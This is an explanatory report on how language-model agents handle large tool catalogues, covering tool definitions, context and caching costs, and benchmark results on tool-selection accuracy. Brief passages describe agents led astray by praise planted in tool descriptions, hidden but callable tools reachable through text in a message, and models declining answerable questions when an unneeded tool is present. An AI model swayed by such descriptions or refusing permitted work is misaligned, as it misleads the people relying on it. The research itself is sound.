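# Managing large tool sets for language model agents

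## What tools are and why agents now have so many

A language model produces text. To look up an order, send an email or change a file, it needs a tool, which is a function outside the model that other software can run at the model's request. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and using the results to decide what to do next.

Early agents had a few tools that a developer had written by hand for one job. An agent in 2026 may have hundreds or thousands, many written by people its user has never heard of. A long tool list takes up space that the model needs for the task, can lead it to choose the wrong tool, and makes it harder for people to know and limit what the agent can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes tools as defining an agent's action space, the set of actions it can take in the world. For instance, ChatGPT can read a user's Google Drive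 only if the user switches on a Drive tool, or supplies a browser or code tool together with credentials. Without tools for acting, a model cannot delete a user's files, though its answers can still mislead the user.

### One tool call from start to finish

A developer first has to describe each tool to the model. The description, called a tool definition, is plain text in JSON, a common format for structured data. A short one for searching a mailbox could look like this:

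```json
{
  "name": "search_email",
  "description": "Find messages in the user's mailbox. Returns sender, date and subject, newest first. Does not return attachments.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string", "description": "Words to look for" },
      "limit": { "type": "integer", "description": "Most messages to return" }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
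  }
}
```

The model writes the name to call the tool. The description explains what the tool does and what it doesn't do. The schema lists the parameters the model can fill in, which here are a query (text, required) and a limit (a whole number, optional). This example is too brief by the standard of Anthropic's *Define tools*, which calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in tool performance and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. The model never sees the code behind the definition, so two tools with similar wording look similar to it even if their code does very different things.

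Suppose the user asks whether Maria has sent the March invoice. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model a request containing the question and the tool definitions. Anthropic's service writes the definitions into the system prompt, the block of instructions before the conversation, and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for OpenAI's models. Instead of answering, the model then generates a structured call to `search_email`, with "Maria March invoice" as the query and 5 as the limit.

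Nothing has happened in the mailbox yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness reads the call, runs the search and sends a second request containing the original messages, the model's call and the search result. The model reads these and either answers the user or writes another call, perhaps to open one of the emails it found. The loop ends when a response contains no call. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's servers do this work instead of the harness, and the developer sees only the outcome.

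### The context window and the prompt cache

Every request in this loop includes the tool definitions again. If they total D tokens and the task takes n requests, the model processes n × D tokens of definitions, whether or not it uses the tools. (A token is the unit in which models process text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one.) The rest of the request grows with each step because, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Efficient Agents*, each step's output becomes part of the next step's input.

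The tool definitions, system prompt, messages, tool results and the text the model is generating must all fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's current models have a window of one million tokens, and several older ones have 200,000. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, so a long list of tool definitions may make the model less reliable even if it fits.

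Prompt caching lowers the price of this repetition. The service stores its computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later request begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a system in which a stored beginning lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it. The match has to be exact because the service identifies a stored beginning by a hash, a short value computed from everything up to a marked point.

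The order of the text therefore matters. Anthropic's prompts begin with the tools, followed by the system prompt and then the messages. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* explains that editing a single tool definition invalidates the entire cache, including a long conversation that has not changed. Swapping tools in and out of the list at every step may therefore make prompts shorter but cost more. Caching also doesn't save space in the context window, since cached tokens occupy it like any others.

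### From a handful of functions to more than a million

Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, a page from when Claude 3 was new, recommended that developers give the model no more than three to five tools in the format it describes. In 2023, Yujia Qin and colleagues had already built ToolLLM, a project to train and test models on more than 16,000 APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another) from the marketplace RapidAPI. That collection was for research, though, and a company that wanted its agent to use a calendar or a customer database still had to write the connection itself.

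The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, removed most of that work. It lets programs called servers offer tools to any compatible agent. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness sends a server a `tools/list` request to get its tool definitions and a `tools/call` request to run one of the tools. The harness can copy the definitions straight into the model's context. Connecting another server takes little effort and may add dozens of tools, including many that the user did not have in mind. Tool names need to be unique only within a server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that the harness add prefixes to tell them apart.

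The largest count so far comes from Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They gathered 368,754 valid listings from 17 marketplaces, which pointed to 124,267 different servers. They extracted 1,328,233 tools, or about 12 per server, from the source code of the 110,482 servers in the seven most common programming languages. Stein's collection, which covers tools created up to February 2026, held 177,436.

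This growth has several causes. Many servers simply wrap existing APIs. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an analysis of 116 official servers in which 92% of the tools were bare API wrappers. Those tools exposed a median of only 19% of the available operations, so many more could be added. AI also helps write many new servers. Stein detected AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Developers also often duplicate existing tools. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools, on different servers, that all send an email through Gmail, and 98.5% of the tools they could classify had at least one functional equivalent.

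These figures count published code, much of which may never run. About a fifth of the tools that Tang and colleagues extracted had no readable description or no usable signature (the part of the code that names a function's parameters). *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched for MCP servers that were live on the internet in July 2026 and confirmed about 640. It describes that count as a conservative lower bound and cites an estimate from May of more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints. Such a scan would miss servers that run on a user's own computer. Many tools are available to connect, but the number in real use is therefore uncertain.

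The two large surveys also differ on what the tools are for. Stein classes 67% of published tools as software-related, while Tang and colleagues put 15% under software development. Much of the gap probably comes from the categories they used. Stein matched tools to occupational tasks and grouped software with other IT work, whereas Tang and colleagues treated infrastructure, data, the web and artificial intelligence as separate domains.

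### What 58 tools cost

The practical difficulty begins with far fewer than a million definitions, a number no agent loads. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* illustrates this with five MCP servers that a software team might connect. GitHub stores code, Slack carries workplace messages, and the other three help engineers monitor running systems. The last column shows Anthropic's approximate token counts divided by the number of tools.

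| Server | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

The model reads these 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything. GitHub accounts for almost half of them. Slack has fewer than a third as many tools as GitHub but uses nearly as many tokens, because its definitions are more than twice as long, so the number of tools is only a rough guide to the space they take. Adding Jira, a system for tracking tasks, brings another 17,000 tokens, and Anthropic reports that definitions have reached 134,000 tokens in its own work. The fixed instructions that make tool use possible take only 286 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*.

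How much this matters depends on the size of the model's context window. The five servers' tool definitions fill more than a quarter of a 200,000-token window but only 5.5% of a one-million-token window. Larger windows have made it much less likely that definitions alone will leave too little room for the task.

Caching has similarly reduced the cost of sending tool definitions. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, $10 per million to write to the five-minute cache and $0.20 per million to read from it. For a task of 20 requests, 55,000 tokens of definitions cost $8.80 without caching. With caching, they cost about $0.76: $0.55 for the first request and about $0.01 for each of the other 19. The saving lasts only while the tool list stays the same and each request arrives before the cache expires.

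Saving space and money is therefore a weaker reason to keep the tool list short than it used to be, at least for users of the newest models, but the effect on accuracy is a separate issue. OpenAI still suggests, as a soft guideline, starting each turn with fewer than 20 functions. Both companies also offer tool search, which lets the model look up more tools during a task.

### Catalogue, visible tools and callable tools

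Saying that an agent "has" a tool can mean that the tool is in the catalogue, visible, or callable. The catalogue is the full set of tools registered with the system. A tool is visible at a given step if its full definition is in the model's context. It is callable if the harness would carry out a call to it.

Suppose an agent watches a mailbox for invoices and has a catalogue of five tools. The operator wants it to read mail but not send any, and a developer has hidden two tools that the task does not seem to need.

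| Tool | In the catalogue | Visible | Callable |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_email` | yes | yes | yes |
| `read_email` | yes | yes | yes |
| `send_email` | yes | yes | no |
| `delete_email` | yes | no | yes |
| `export_mailbox` | yes | no | no |

The model can write a valid call to `send_email` and get an error back, which wastes a step but sends no mail. `delete_email` is more dangerous. The developer removed its definition from the context, but the harness can still run it because it has full access to the mailbox. The model could guess the name from the other tools' names or find it in the text of a message, and the call would then succeed. Hiding a tool makes a call to it less likely, but only a check in the harness, or in the service behind it, ensures that the call can't succeed.

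Real systems draw the same distinctions. Anthropic's *Tool reference* explains that developers can disable individual tools in its sets for controlling a computer or a browser so that the model doesn't see them, and tells developers to return an error if the model names a disabled tool anyway. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting keeps the whole list in the prompt, which preserves the cache, but lets the model call only some of the tools. Under MCP, a server may return a shorter list to a caller with fewer permissions, so two users of the same server can start from different catalogues.

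### Scoring a choice of tools

Researchers who test how well models choose tools often report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the tools called that were valid. Recall is the share of the valid tools that the model called. Suppose three tools would be valid for a request, and the model calls two tools, of which one is valid. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

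F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 / (5/6) = 0.4

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model can't score well by calling every tool. If a model called all 58 tools in Anthropic's example when three were valid, its recall would be 1 and its precision about 0.05. Its F1 would be about 0.1, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.53.

Recall depends on which tools count as valid, so in a catalogue with many near-duplicates it can be low even when the agent completes the task. If a request requires all three valid tools, a recall of 1/3 means that two-thirds of the job is missing. If the three are interchangeable, like the tools that send Gmail, one correct call finishes the job but recall is still 1/3.

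## How far performance falls as the tool list grows

Models choose tools less accurately from a longer list, but the size of the loss varies widely. On requests that did not name a tool, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 16 and 23 points of F1 as the list grew from 51 tools to 584. In a different test, several newer models showed no loss as the list grew from 8 tools to 128. Much of the difference comes from how clearly the request points to a tool and how much the harness lets the model write before it must act.

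### Early tests

*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati et al., 2025) was one of the first systematic tests of how performance changes as the tool list grows. The researchers took 858 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool calling, and padded each request's tool list with random functions from the rest of the leaderboard. The lists ranged from about 49 tools (8,192 tokens) to about 741 (120,000 tokens). The researchers also varied the correct tool's position in the list.

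The reported losses range from 7% to 85%, excluding Mistral-large, whose accuracy fell to zero. Accuracies are easier to interpret than losses, so the table gives each model's best and worst accuracy across all lengths and positions. It covers six of the nine models on the simplest set of requests.

| Model | Best accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.91 | 0.45 |
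| ToolACE-8B | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-large | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Some of these failures were badly formatted calls, which were among the most common errors, rather than wrong tool choices. With the longest lists, Mistral-large also became wordy and invented function names. Those lists nearly filled the models' context windows of about 128,000 tokens. The same 741 tools would take up 12% of a one-million-token window, so these results are better evidence of how models perform near their context limits than of how they handle 741 tools in general.

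Gan and Sun (2025), in *RAG-MCP*, reported that performance fell with much shorter lists. They gave one model, qwen-max-0125, 20 web-search tasks and placed the one suitable MCP server among as many as 11,100. The model succeeded more than 90% of the time when the right server was in the first 30 positions. Its results were inconsistent from positions 31 to 70, and it mostly failed beyond about position 100.

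It is hard to know what this test measured, because Gan and Sun describe the model as choosing from the whole list but blame the failures at large sizes on their retriever, a program that picks tools before the model sees any. Their better-known result, 43% accuracy with the retriever and 14% without it, compares two methods rather than two list lengths. The prompts without the retriever averaged only 2,134 tokens, too few to hold a long list.

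### A working catalogue of 584 tools

Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, used the catalogue of a deployed office assistant, which has 110 "agents" with 584 tools in total. Each agent is a bundle of tools for one service, such as Gmail with more than 15 actions or Jira with more than 20. Many of the bundles overlap because the catalogue includes several email programs, writing aids and project trackers.

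GPT-4o wrote 4,105 test requests. Some name the tool, as in "send a Gmail", while others only describe the need, as in "email the team about Monday's deadline". Each request comes with a list of every valid tool, and the scoring counts only those present in the catalogue being tested. Gillespie and Perry tested eight catalogue sizes. For the smaller ones, they drew three random sets of bundles and, in most cases, averaged the results.

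When the request named the tool, F1 stayed above 90% at every size. The other requests gave these results (F1, in percent):

| Visible tools | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 66.3 |
| 120 | 57.4 | 56.1 | 66.8 |
| 230 | 55.1 | 51.3 | 64.4 |
| 325 | 50.4 | 48.7 | 56.2 |
| 430 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 51.1 |
| 584 | 40.6 | 42.1 | 45.9 |

Sonnet 4.5 lost only 2 points as the list grew from 51 tools to 230, but more than 18 points as it grew from 230 to 584. GPT-5.1 had already lost 6 points by 120 tools. Gillespie and Perry find that performance starts to drop more steeply between 40 and 60 bundles, or 230 to 325 tools, and expect this range to differ in other catalogues.

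Most of the fall was in recall. GPT-5.4's recall fell from 55% to 37%, while its precision fell from 68% to 60%. Part of the drop in recall comes from the way near-duplicate tools affect scoring. As the catalogue grew, the average number of valid tools per request rose from 1.6 to 3.2, so the recall of a model that made one correct call and stopped would fall from roughly 63% to 31%.

Gillespie and Perry checked whether the larger catalogues had brought in harder requests. They followed 731 requests whose target tools were present at every size, and GPT-5.4's F1 still fell from 58.2% to 43.3%. This rules out harder requests as the main cause, but the scoring effect remains, because more tools became valid for the same requests as the catalogue grew.

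A more practical measure is how often the model calls at least one valid tool. With all 584 tools visible, GPT-5.4 did so for 69% of requests. The share it got entirely right fell from 39% with the smallest tool list to 17% with the largest, but partly correct answers made up much of the difference. The 16-point drop in F1 therefore probably overstates the loss to a user, although a model that calls no valid tool for almost a third of requests is still a poor assistant.

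The models did worse on real requests than on synthetic ones. Gillespie and Perry had three linguists label 1,435 requests from the assistant's users, none of which named a tool. With 584 tools visible, F1 was 28% for GPT-5.4, 32% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for GPT-5.1. These scores were 14 to 21 points lower than with 120 tools, about the same drop as on the synthetic requests over that range.

All of these scores measure a single step. The model had no chance to read an error, try another tool or ask the user which email program they meant. An agent working in a loop can do all three, so it could finish a larger share of tasks than these scores suggest.

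### The retrieval gap and the confusion gap

A model can fail to find the right tool in a long list, or find it and still choose another. To separate these problems, Gillespie and Perry built an ideal 20-tool shortlist for each request, made up of every valid tool and enough random ones to fill the remaining places. No real system could build this list, since that requires knowing the valid tools in advance, but the list shows how well the model would do if retrieval were perfect.

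They compared it with a practical shortlist of 20 tools, chosen by how similar each definition was in meaning to the request. These are the F1 scores for GPT-5.4:

| What the model sees | Catalogue of 51 tools | Catalogue of 584 tools |
|---|---|---|
| The whole catalogue | 58.2 | 42.1 |
| Practical shortlist of 20 | 64.7 | 52.5 |
| Ideal shortlist of 20 | 79.0 | 68.8 |

The retrieval gap is the difference between the two shortlists' scores with the full catalogue, 68.8 − 52.5, or about 16 points. A better retriever could recover some or all of it. The confusion gap is the drop in the ideal shortlist's score, 79.0 − 68.8, or about 10 points. No retriever can recover those points, because the ideal shortlist already included every valid tool. List length can't explain the drop, since the list had 20 places both times.

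The name "confusion gap" is a little misleading. Gillespie and Perry acknowledge that part of the gap comes from the growing number of valid tools, which lowers recall even if the model doesn't confuse any tools. They argue that confusion also contributes, because GPT-5.4's precision fell by 8 points and extra valid tools can't lower precision.

However, that fall occurred with the whole catalogue visible. With the practical shortlist, precision fell only slightly, from 73.7% to 72.5%. This suggests that much of the confusion gap consists of valid tools that the model did not call. The evidence isn't decisive, because extra valid tools also make it easier to pick one by chance, which could hide some confusion.

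The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain too. Gillespie and Perry estimate that the ideal scores are about 4 points too high, because the ideal shortlist always put a correct tool first and GPT-5.4 tended to choose tools near the top. The random tools that filled the remaining places were also easier to rule out than the similar ones a real retriever returns.

### Eight tools against 128

*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whole tasks and removed the ambiguity about which tools were valid. Its 36 groups of tasks involve made-up accounting, email, file and calendar records. In one, the model must look up a case's status, promised date and contact, then decide whether to escalate it. The model is given the same task with 8, 32 or 128 tools, always including the ones it needs.

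Each extra tool is a near-copy of a useful one and differs only in its workspace, region or collection of records. The request states all three, and the system prompt tells the model to use only tools that match exactly. A longer list therefore adds similar options but no new valid answers. A program checks the final answer, the records cited and any changes made, so the score does not depend on another model's judgement.

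Xu and colleagues tested models from seven organisations in 21 configurations, each combining a model with a particular provider and settings. Increasing the number of tools from 8 to 128 lowered the success rate by an average of 12.3 points (95% interval: 9.9 to 14.6). The harness made the task somewhat easier by removing the unneeded tools as soon as the model had called a useful one. When all 128 tools stayed visible throughout, the success rate fell by 17.5 points.

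The 128 tool definitions in this test are short. They total about 55,000 bytes, or roughly 100 tokens each, while the 58 tools in Anthropic's five-server example average 950 tokens. The benchmark therefore tests the effect of many similar options more than the effect of a very long prompt.

### Responses cut off before the first call

Most of the 12.3-point loss had little to do with choosing the wrong tool. The harness capped each response at 1,024 tokens and ended the task if a response reached that limit. The cap is generous for a tool call. In successful tasks, half of the responses used at most 152 tokens, and 99% used at most 476.

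Some providers count a model's reasoning, the working it writes before it answers, towards its token limit. A model that sees 128 similar tools may reason about them at length and run out of tokens before it writes the call. Xu and colleagues found that 1.6% of tasks ended because the model hit the limit with 8 tools, and 13.6% with 128. Of the 411 tasks that ended this way with 128 tools, the model had not yet made a call in 391.

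For nine configurations, the provider reported the number of reasoning tokens. The limit cut off 171 first responses in this group, and 120 of them contained only reasoning. Most came from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Xu and colleagues compared 3,024 pairs of runs in which the same configuration did the same task with 8 tools and with 128. In 472 pairs only the run with 8 tools succeeded, and in 101 only the run with 128 did. The success rate was therefore (472 − 101) / 3,024, or 12.3 percentage points, lower with 128 tools. In 343 of the 472 pairs where only the run with 8 tools succeeded, the output limit had cut off the run with 128.

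The benchmark's grader checks a list of conditions in order and records the first one that a failed task did not meet. Across all the experiments, it put 849 failures under tool selection. The model had made no call in any of them, which an ordinary error report would have hidden.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the output limit caused the loss by raising it for the six configurations with the most cut-off responses (two GLM-5.3 models, two Qwen Flash models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran these with limits of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens.

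| Six worst-affected configurations | Limit of 1,024 tokens | Limit of 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cut off with 128 tools | 31% to 70% | at most 1.4% |
| Loss of success, 8 to 128 tools | 43.7 points | 2.7 points |

With the higher limit, the models had room to finish reasoning and write the call. The remaining loss is small but probably real, with an interval of 0.9 to 4.7 points.

A smaller increase can make it seem that the limit doesn't matter. In an earlier experiment, Xu and colleagues raised the limit only fourfold. For GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, the two configurations with the most cut-off responses in the main runs, the loss shrank only from 23.6 points to 21.3. But the limit was still cutting off 20% to 25% of their tasks with 128 tools.

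Truncation may have affected other studies. Gillespie and Perry do not report how many responses hit an output limit. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that the rate at which models made no call rose from 8% to 19% as the tool definitions took up more of the context. The paper treats this as refusal, but a simple count would not distinguish refusals from responses that ran out of tokens.

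### Losses that output limits do not explain

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the clearest exception. It lost 18.1 points when the list grew from 8 tools to 128, but the output limit ended only 0.7% of its tasks with the longer list, so a higher limit would probably recover little of that loss.

Two OpenAI models had trouble only when all 128 tools stayed visible throughout the task. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 16.7 points and GPT-5.6 Terra lost 11.1. When the harness shortened the list after the first useful call, Terra lost 2.1 points and Luna gained 2.8, and neither had a response cut off. Their difficulty therefore seems to have come after that call. Shortening the list hides this kind of loss, so the results with the full list are a better guide to how an ordinary agent would perform.

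Xu and colleagues also checked their result on ToolSandbox, an existing benchmark with its own tasks and scoring. They ran 12 configurations on 32 scenarios, comparing the benchmark's chosen tools for each scenario with the complete set. Showing every tool added about 16,900 tokens and almost one extra request per task. Success fell by 2.9 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 7.0 to a gain of 0.5, so there may have been no loss. Adding just ten irrelevant tools increased token use by about 5,300 and changed success by half a point.

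*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent based on a Qwen model completed nine of ten tasks with both 42 and 200 tools, but its token use per task rose from about 87,000 to 164,000. With 2,000 tools, the definitions overflowed the context window and the agent completed none of the tasks. Ten tasks are too few to detect a modest loss of accuracy, but the increase in token use and the failure at 2,000 tools are clear enough.

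### Results for the newest models

Xu and colleagues included models from the GPT-6 and Claude 5 generations. The table shows the change in success, in points, when the list grows from 8 tools to 128. The first column of results covers runs in which the harness shortens the list after the first useful call, and the last column gives the share of those runs with 128 tools that hit the output limit. The table also includes two weaker results from other companies for comparison.

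| Model | Shortened list | Full list throughout | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0 | −4.2 | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | +1.4 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | −1.4 | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.4 | −1.4 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −9.0 | −4.2 | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −18.1 | −20.8 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −52.1 | −50.0 | 67.4% |

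GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 handled 128 tools about as well as 8. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat worse with the shortened list, and both had responses cut off. Recent models can still do worse, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did, but its drop reflects the 1,024-token limit more than its ability to choose tools. With the higher limit, it lost only 2.1 points.

Differences of a few points between individual models mean little here. When Xu and colleagues ran a sample of tasks three times, the outcomes disagreed for 12% of those tasks. They also reran GPT-6 Luna under the original output limit as part of the experiment with the higher limit, and it lost 3.1 points, with an interval from a loss of 8.0 to a gain of 2.4. Its 0.0 in the table therefore means that any loss is probably small.

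These results are compatible with Gillespie and Perry's, because the two studies set different tasks. Xu and colleagues tell the model exactly how to recognise the right tool. In the comparable case, where the request names the tool, Gillespie and Perry found hardly any difficulty even with 584 tools. The large drops in performance they reported came from vague requests and hundreds of overlapping tools. Neither study tested the newest models under those conditions, and neither included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra at all. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) covers GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, but mainly compares ordinary calls with calls written as code.

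### The thresholds of 20, 30 to 50 and 128 tools

People cite several numbers as the most tools an agent should have. These numbers come from different kinds of statements, and none of the sources below publishes an experiment to support its number.

| Number of tools | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | OpenAI | Advice for the start of a turn |
| 30 to 50 | Anthropic's *Tool search tool* | Statement about Claude's accuracy |
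| Fewer than about 100 | OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* | Guidance for two models from 2025 |
| 128 | Easterbrook and Payne, in *Tool-space Interference* | Second-hand report of an API limit |

OpenAI gives a soft guideline of 20 functions and tells developers to measure performance with different numbers of them. Anthropic goes further, saying that Claude's ability to pick the right tool "degrades significantly" beyond 30 to 50 tools, but it does not say which models and tasks this applies to or how large the drop is.

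In a May 2025 guide, OpenAI wrote that o3 and o4-mini had no hard upper limit on the number of tools. It said that setups with fewer than about 100 tools and 20 arguments per tool resembled the models' training data, and that developers could expect normal reliability within that range. It also warned that extra tools can still cause confusion if their purposes overlap.

When they presented work from the summer of 2025, Easterbrook and Payne of Microsoft Research gave 128 tools as the most that OpenAI's API accepts. That limit cannot apply to every OpenAI interface today, since Gillespie and Perry supplied up to 584 function definitions through the company's Responses API. A model can still perform badly with a list that the service accepts.

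The measurements show no sudden drop at any of these numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same with 120 tools as with 51, and declined steeply only after 230. Yet even five tools can be too many. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed shortlist of five with shorter lists whose length varied by request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1% of the time from the fixed list and 93.1% from the shorter ones.

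Tool definitions vary in length even more than in Anthropic's five-server example. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a PayPal system whose roughly 1,700 tools take 140,200 tokens, or about 80 each. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, 120 tools for managing cloud networks take more than 166,000 tokens on two Qwen models, or about 1,400 each. Only the cloud set would fit under a cap of 128 tools, even though it takes up more of the context than PayPal's.

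The same 120 cloud tools need about 56,000 tokens with a more efficient tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The space required for a given set of tools therefore depends on the model.

Performance also depends on how much the tools overlap. In *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of tools with faulty documentation, agents spent about 13 times the ideal cost whether they had one tool, five or ten. The tools were designed to be clearly different, so adding more gave the agent little more to decide. Ten tools that all search for something could be much harder to tell apart. To find a sensible limit on the number of tools for a particular agent, a developer has to run its real requests with lists of several lengths, and allow enough output for the model to reach its first call.

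## Why models pick the wrong tool from a long list

Output limits cause some of the failures with long lists, but models also choose the wrong tool when they have plenty of room to respond. The best-supported reason is that a longer list tends to contain more tools that resemble the right one. Small models may also give the right tool the most attention and still choose another, and some models stop answering questions they could otherwise answer when an unneeded tool is present. The order of the tools also matters, mostly when nothing else distinguishes them.

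### Similar tools

*Mem2ActBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents use long-term memory, directly tests how similarity between tools affects selection. The test starts with a list that holds only the correct tool, then adds either random tools or the ones closest in meaning to the correct tool. The table shows how often the model selected the correct tool.

| Tools in the list | Random additions | Similar additions |
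|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 69.8% |

Adding one similar tool to the list made the model far worse at choosing the correct tool than adding four random ones. Similar tools also made it worse at filling in the parameters, even when it chose correctly. Its F1 score for parameters was about 23 with four similar tools in the list, compared with 30 when the correct tool was alone.

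Public MCP servers offer many tools with identical or similar names. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports a 2025 survey of 1,470 servers, in which 775 tools shared a name with another tool. The most common name, `search`, appeared on 32 servers. Prefixes distinguish identical names, but they do little to help a model choose between `web_search`, `search_web`, `google_search` and `brave_web_search`, which already have different names.

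Microsoft uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools or agents that are reasonable on their own make the whole system less effective when present together. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail outright.

Microsoft gives the example of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates others that browse the web, write code, use the command line and read files. If a developer adds GitHub's MCP server, the coordinator can do a GitHub task through the website, the `git` command or the new server. Each one works, but they don't share state. Switching to another branch (a parallel version of the code) in the browser does not switch it on the command line, and permission to use the server does not log the agent in to the website. No single choice is wrong, so a test that scores one call at a time would miss problems caused by mixing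 the tools.

The survey shows that the conditions for interference are common. It did not measure how often interference makes agents fail.

### Small differences in wording

When several tools could do the job, minor details of their definitions can decide which one the model calls. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) found 169 public listings named `send_email`, which had 78 different sets of parameters between them. They then gave five models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pairs of email tools that differed in one detail.

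Renaming a tool's recipient field from `to` to `recipient_id` alone made the models avoid the tool. They chose it in only 1% to 10% of trials, probably because the name suggests an ID number and the request gave an email address. When the field was named `receiver`, they chose the tool in 35% to 51% of trials. The drop disappeared when both tools included the same explanation of the field.

This preference can cause mistakes. In another test, the user asked to copy in a second person, which only one of the two tools could do. All five models chose that tool every time. When it also used the name `recipient_id`, three of them chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials.

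Praise in a description has a similar effect. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, added four kinds of praise to one of two otherwise equivalent listings, with phrases such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini chose the praised tool 44 and 43 percentage points more often, respectively. Praise also made both models more likely to choose tools that could not do the job. GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool whose stated limit was too small for the task in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it.

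Stronger models also pick the wrong tool. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted look-alikes among 12 real tools, each designed to expose a particular mistake. Asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, a planted tool described as having "research-grade" power, instead of `convert_units`. Across six commercial models, agents called tools with exaggerated claims in 22% of the tasks that included one. The rate was about 2% or less for tools with stale data, outdated versions or a required input that the agent could not supply.

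On average, 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls in a task went to planted tools, compared with 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. More look-alikes do not always mean more mistakes. Planting all six kinds in every task did not make the commercial models worse, and most of them did better.

### Attention to the right tool

A common explanation for wrong choices is that the model overlooks the right tool in a long list. Chen (2026) tested this in *Looking Is Not Picking* by measuring attention. As a model produces each token, its attention step gives every earlier token a weight and draws more information from those with larger weights. Adding up the weights on one tool definition shows how much the model is drawing on it.

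Chen gave 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard to three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models chose the wrong tool in 198 of the 900 runs. In 80% of these failures, the correct tool received more attention than any other, compared with 21% expected by chance. In about 90%, it received more attention than the tool the model chose.

Chen then tried five ways to repair the failures. Two changed the prompt, by moving the correct tool to the top or repeating its definition. The other three changed the model's computation, by increasing the attention on the correct definition, pushing the model's internal state in a direction associated with the correct tool, or raising the score of the tool's name when the model chose its output.

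| Intervention | Failures repaired | Correct choices broken |
|---|---|---|
| Move the correct tool to the top | 18% | 5% |
| Repeat its definition | 17% | 4% |
| Raise the score of its name | 59% | 0% |
| Increase attention on its definition | 91% | 3% |
| Push the internal state towards it | 91% | 2% |

These figures combine results from the three models. The changes to the prompt repaired at most 23% of failures. Chen concludes that the problem lies in how the model turns attention into a choice. On this account, the correct tool gets more attention than the others, but the difference is too small to determine the choice. Increasing attention worked best in the last quarter of the model's layers, where the choice forms.

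The high repair rates are weaker evidence than they look, because every intervention relied on knowing the right answer, and a strong enough push towards the right tool could fix a mistake whatever its cause. Chen's better evidence comes from a method that did not use the right answer. When the model was unsure, this method took its three most likely tools and picked the one with the most attention. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 89.9%, so the attention held useful information that the model's choice had not used.

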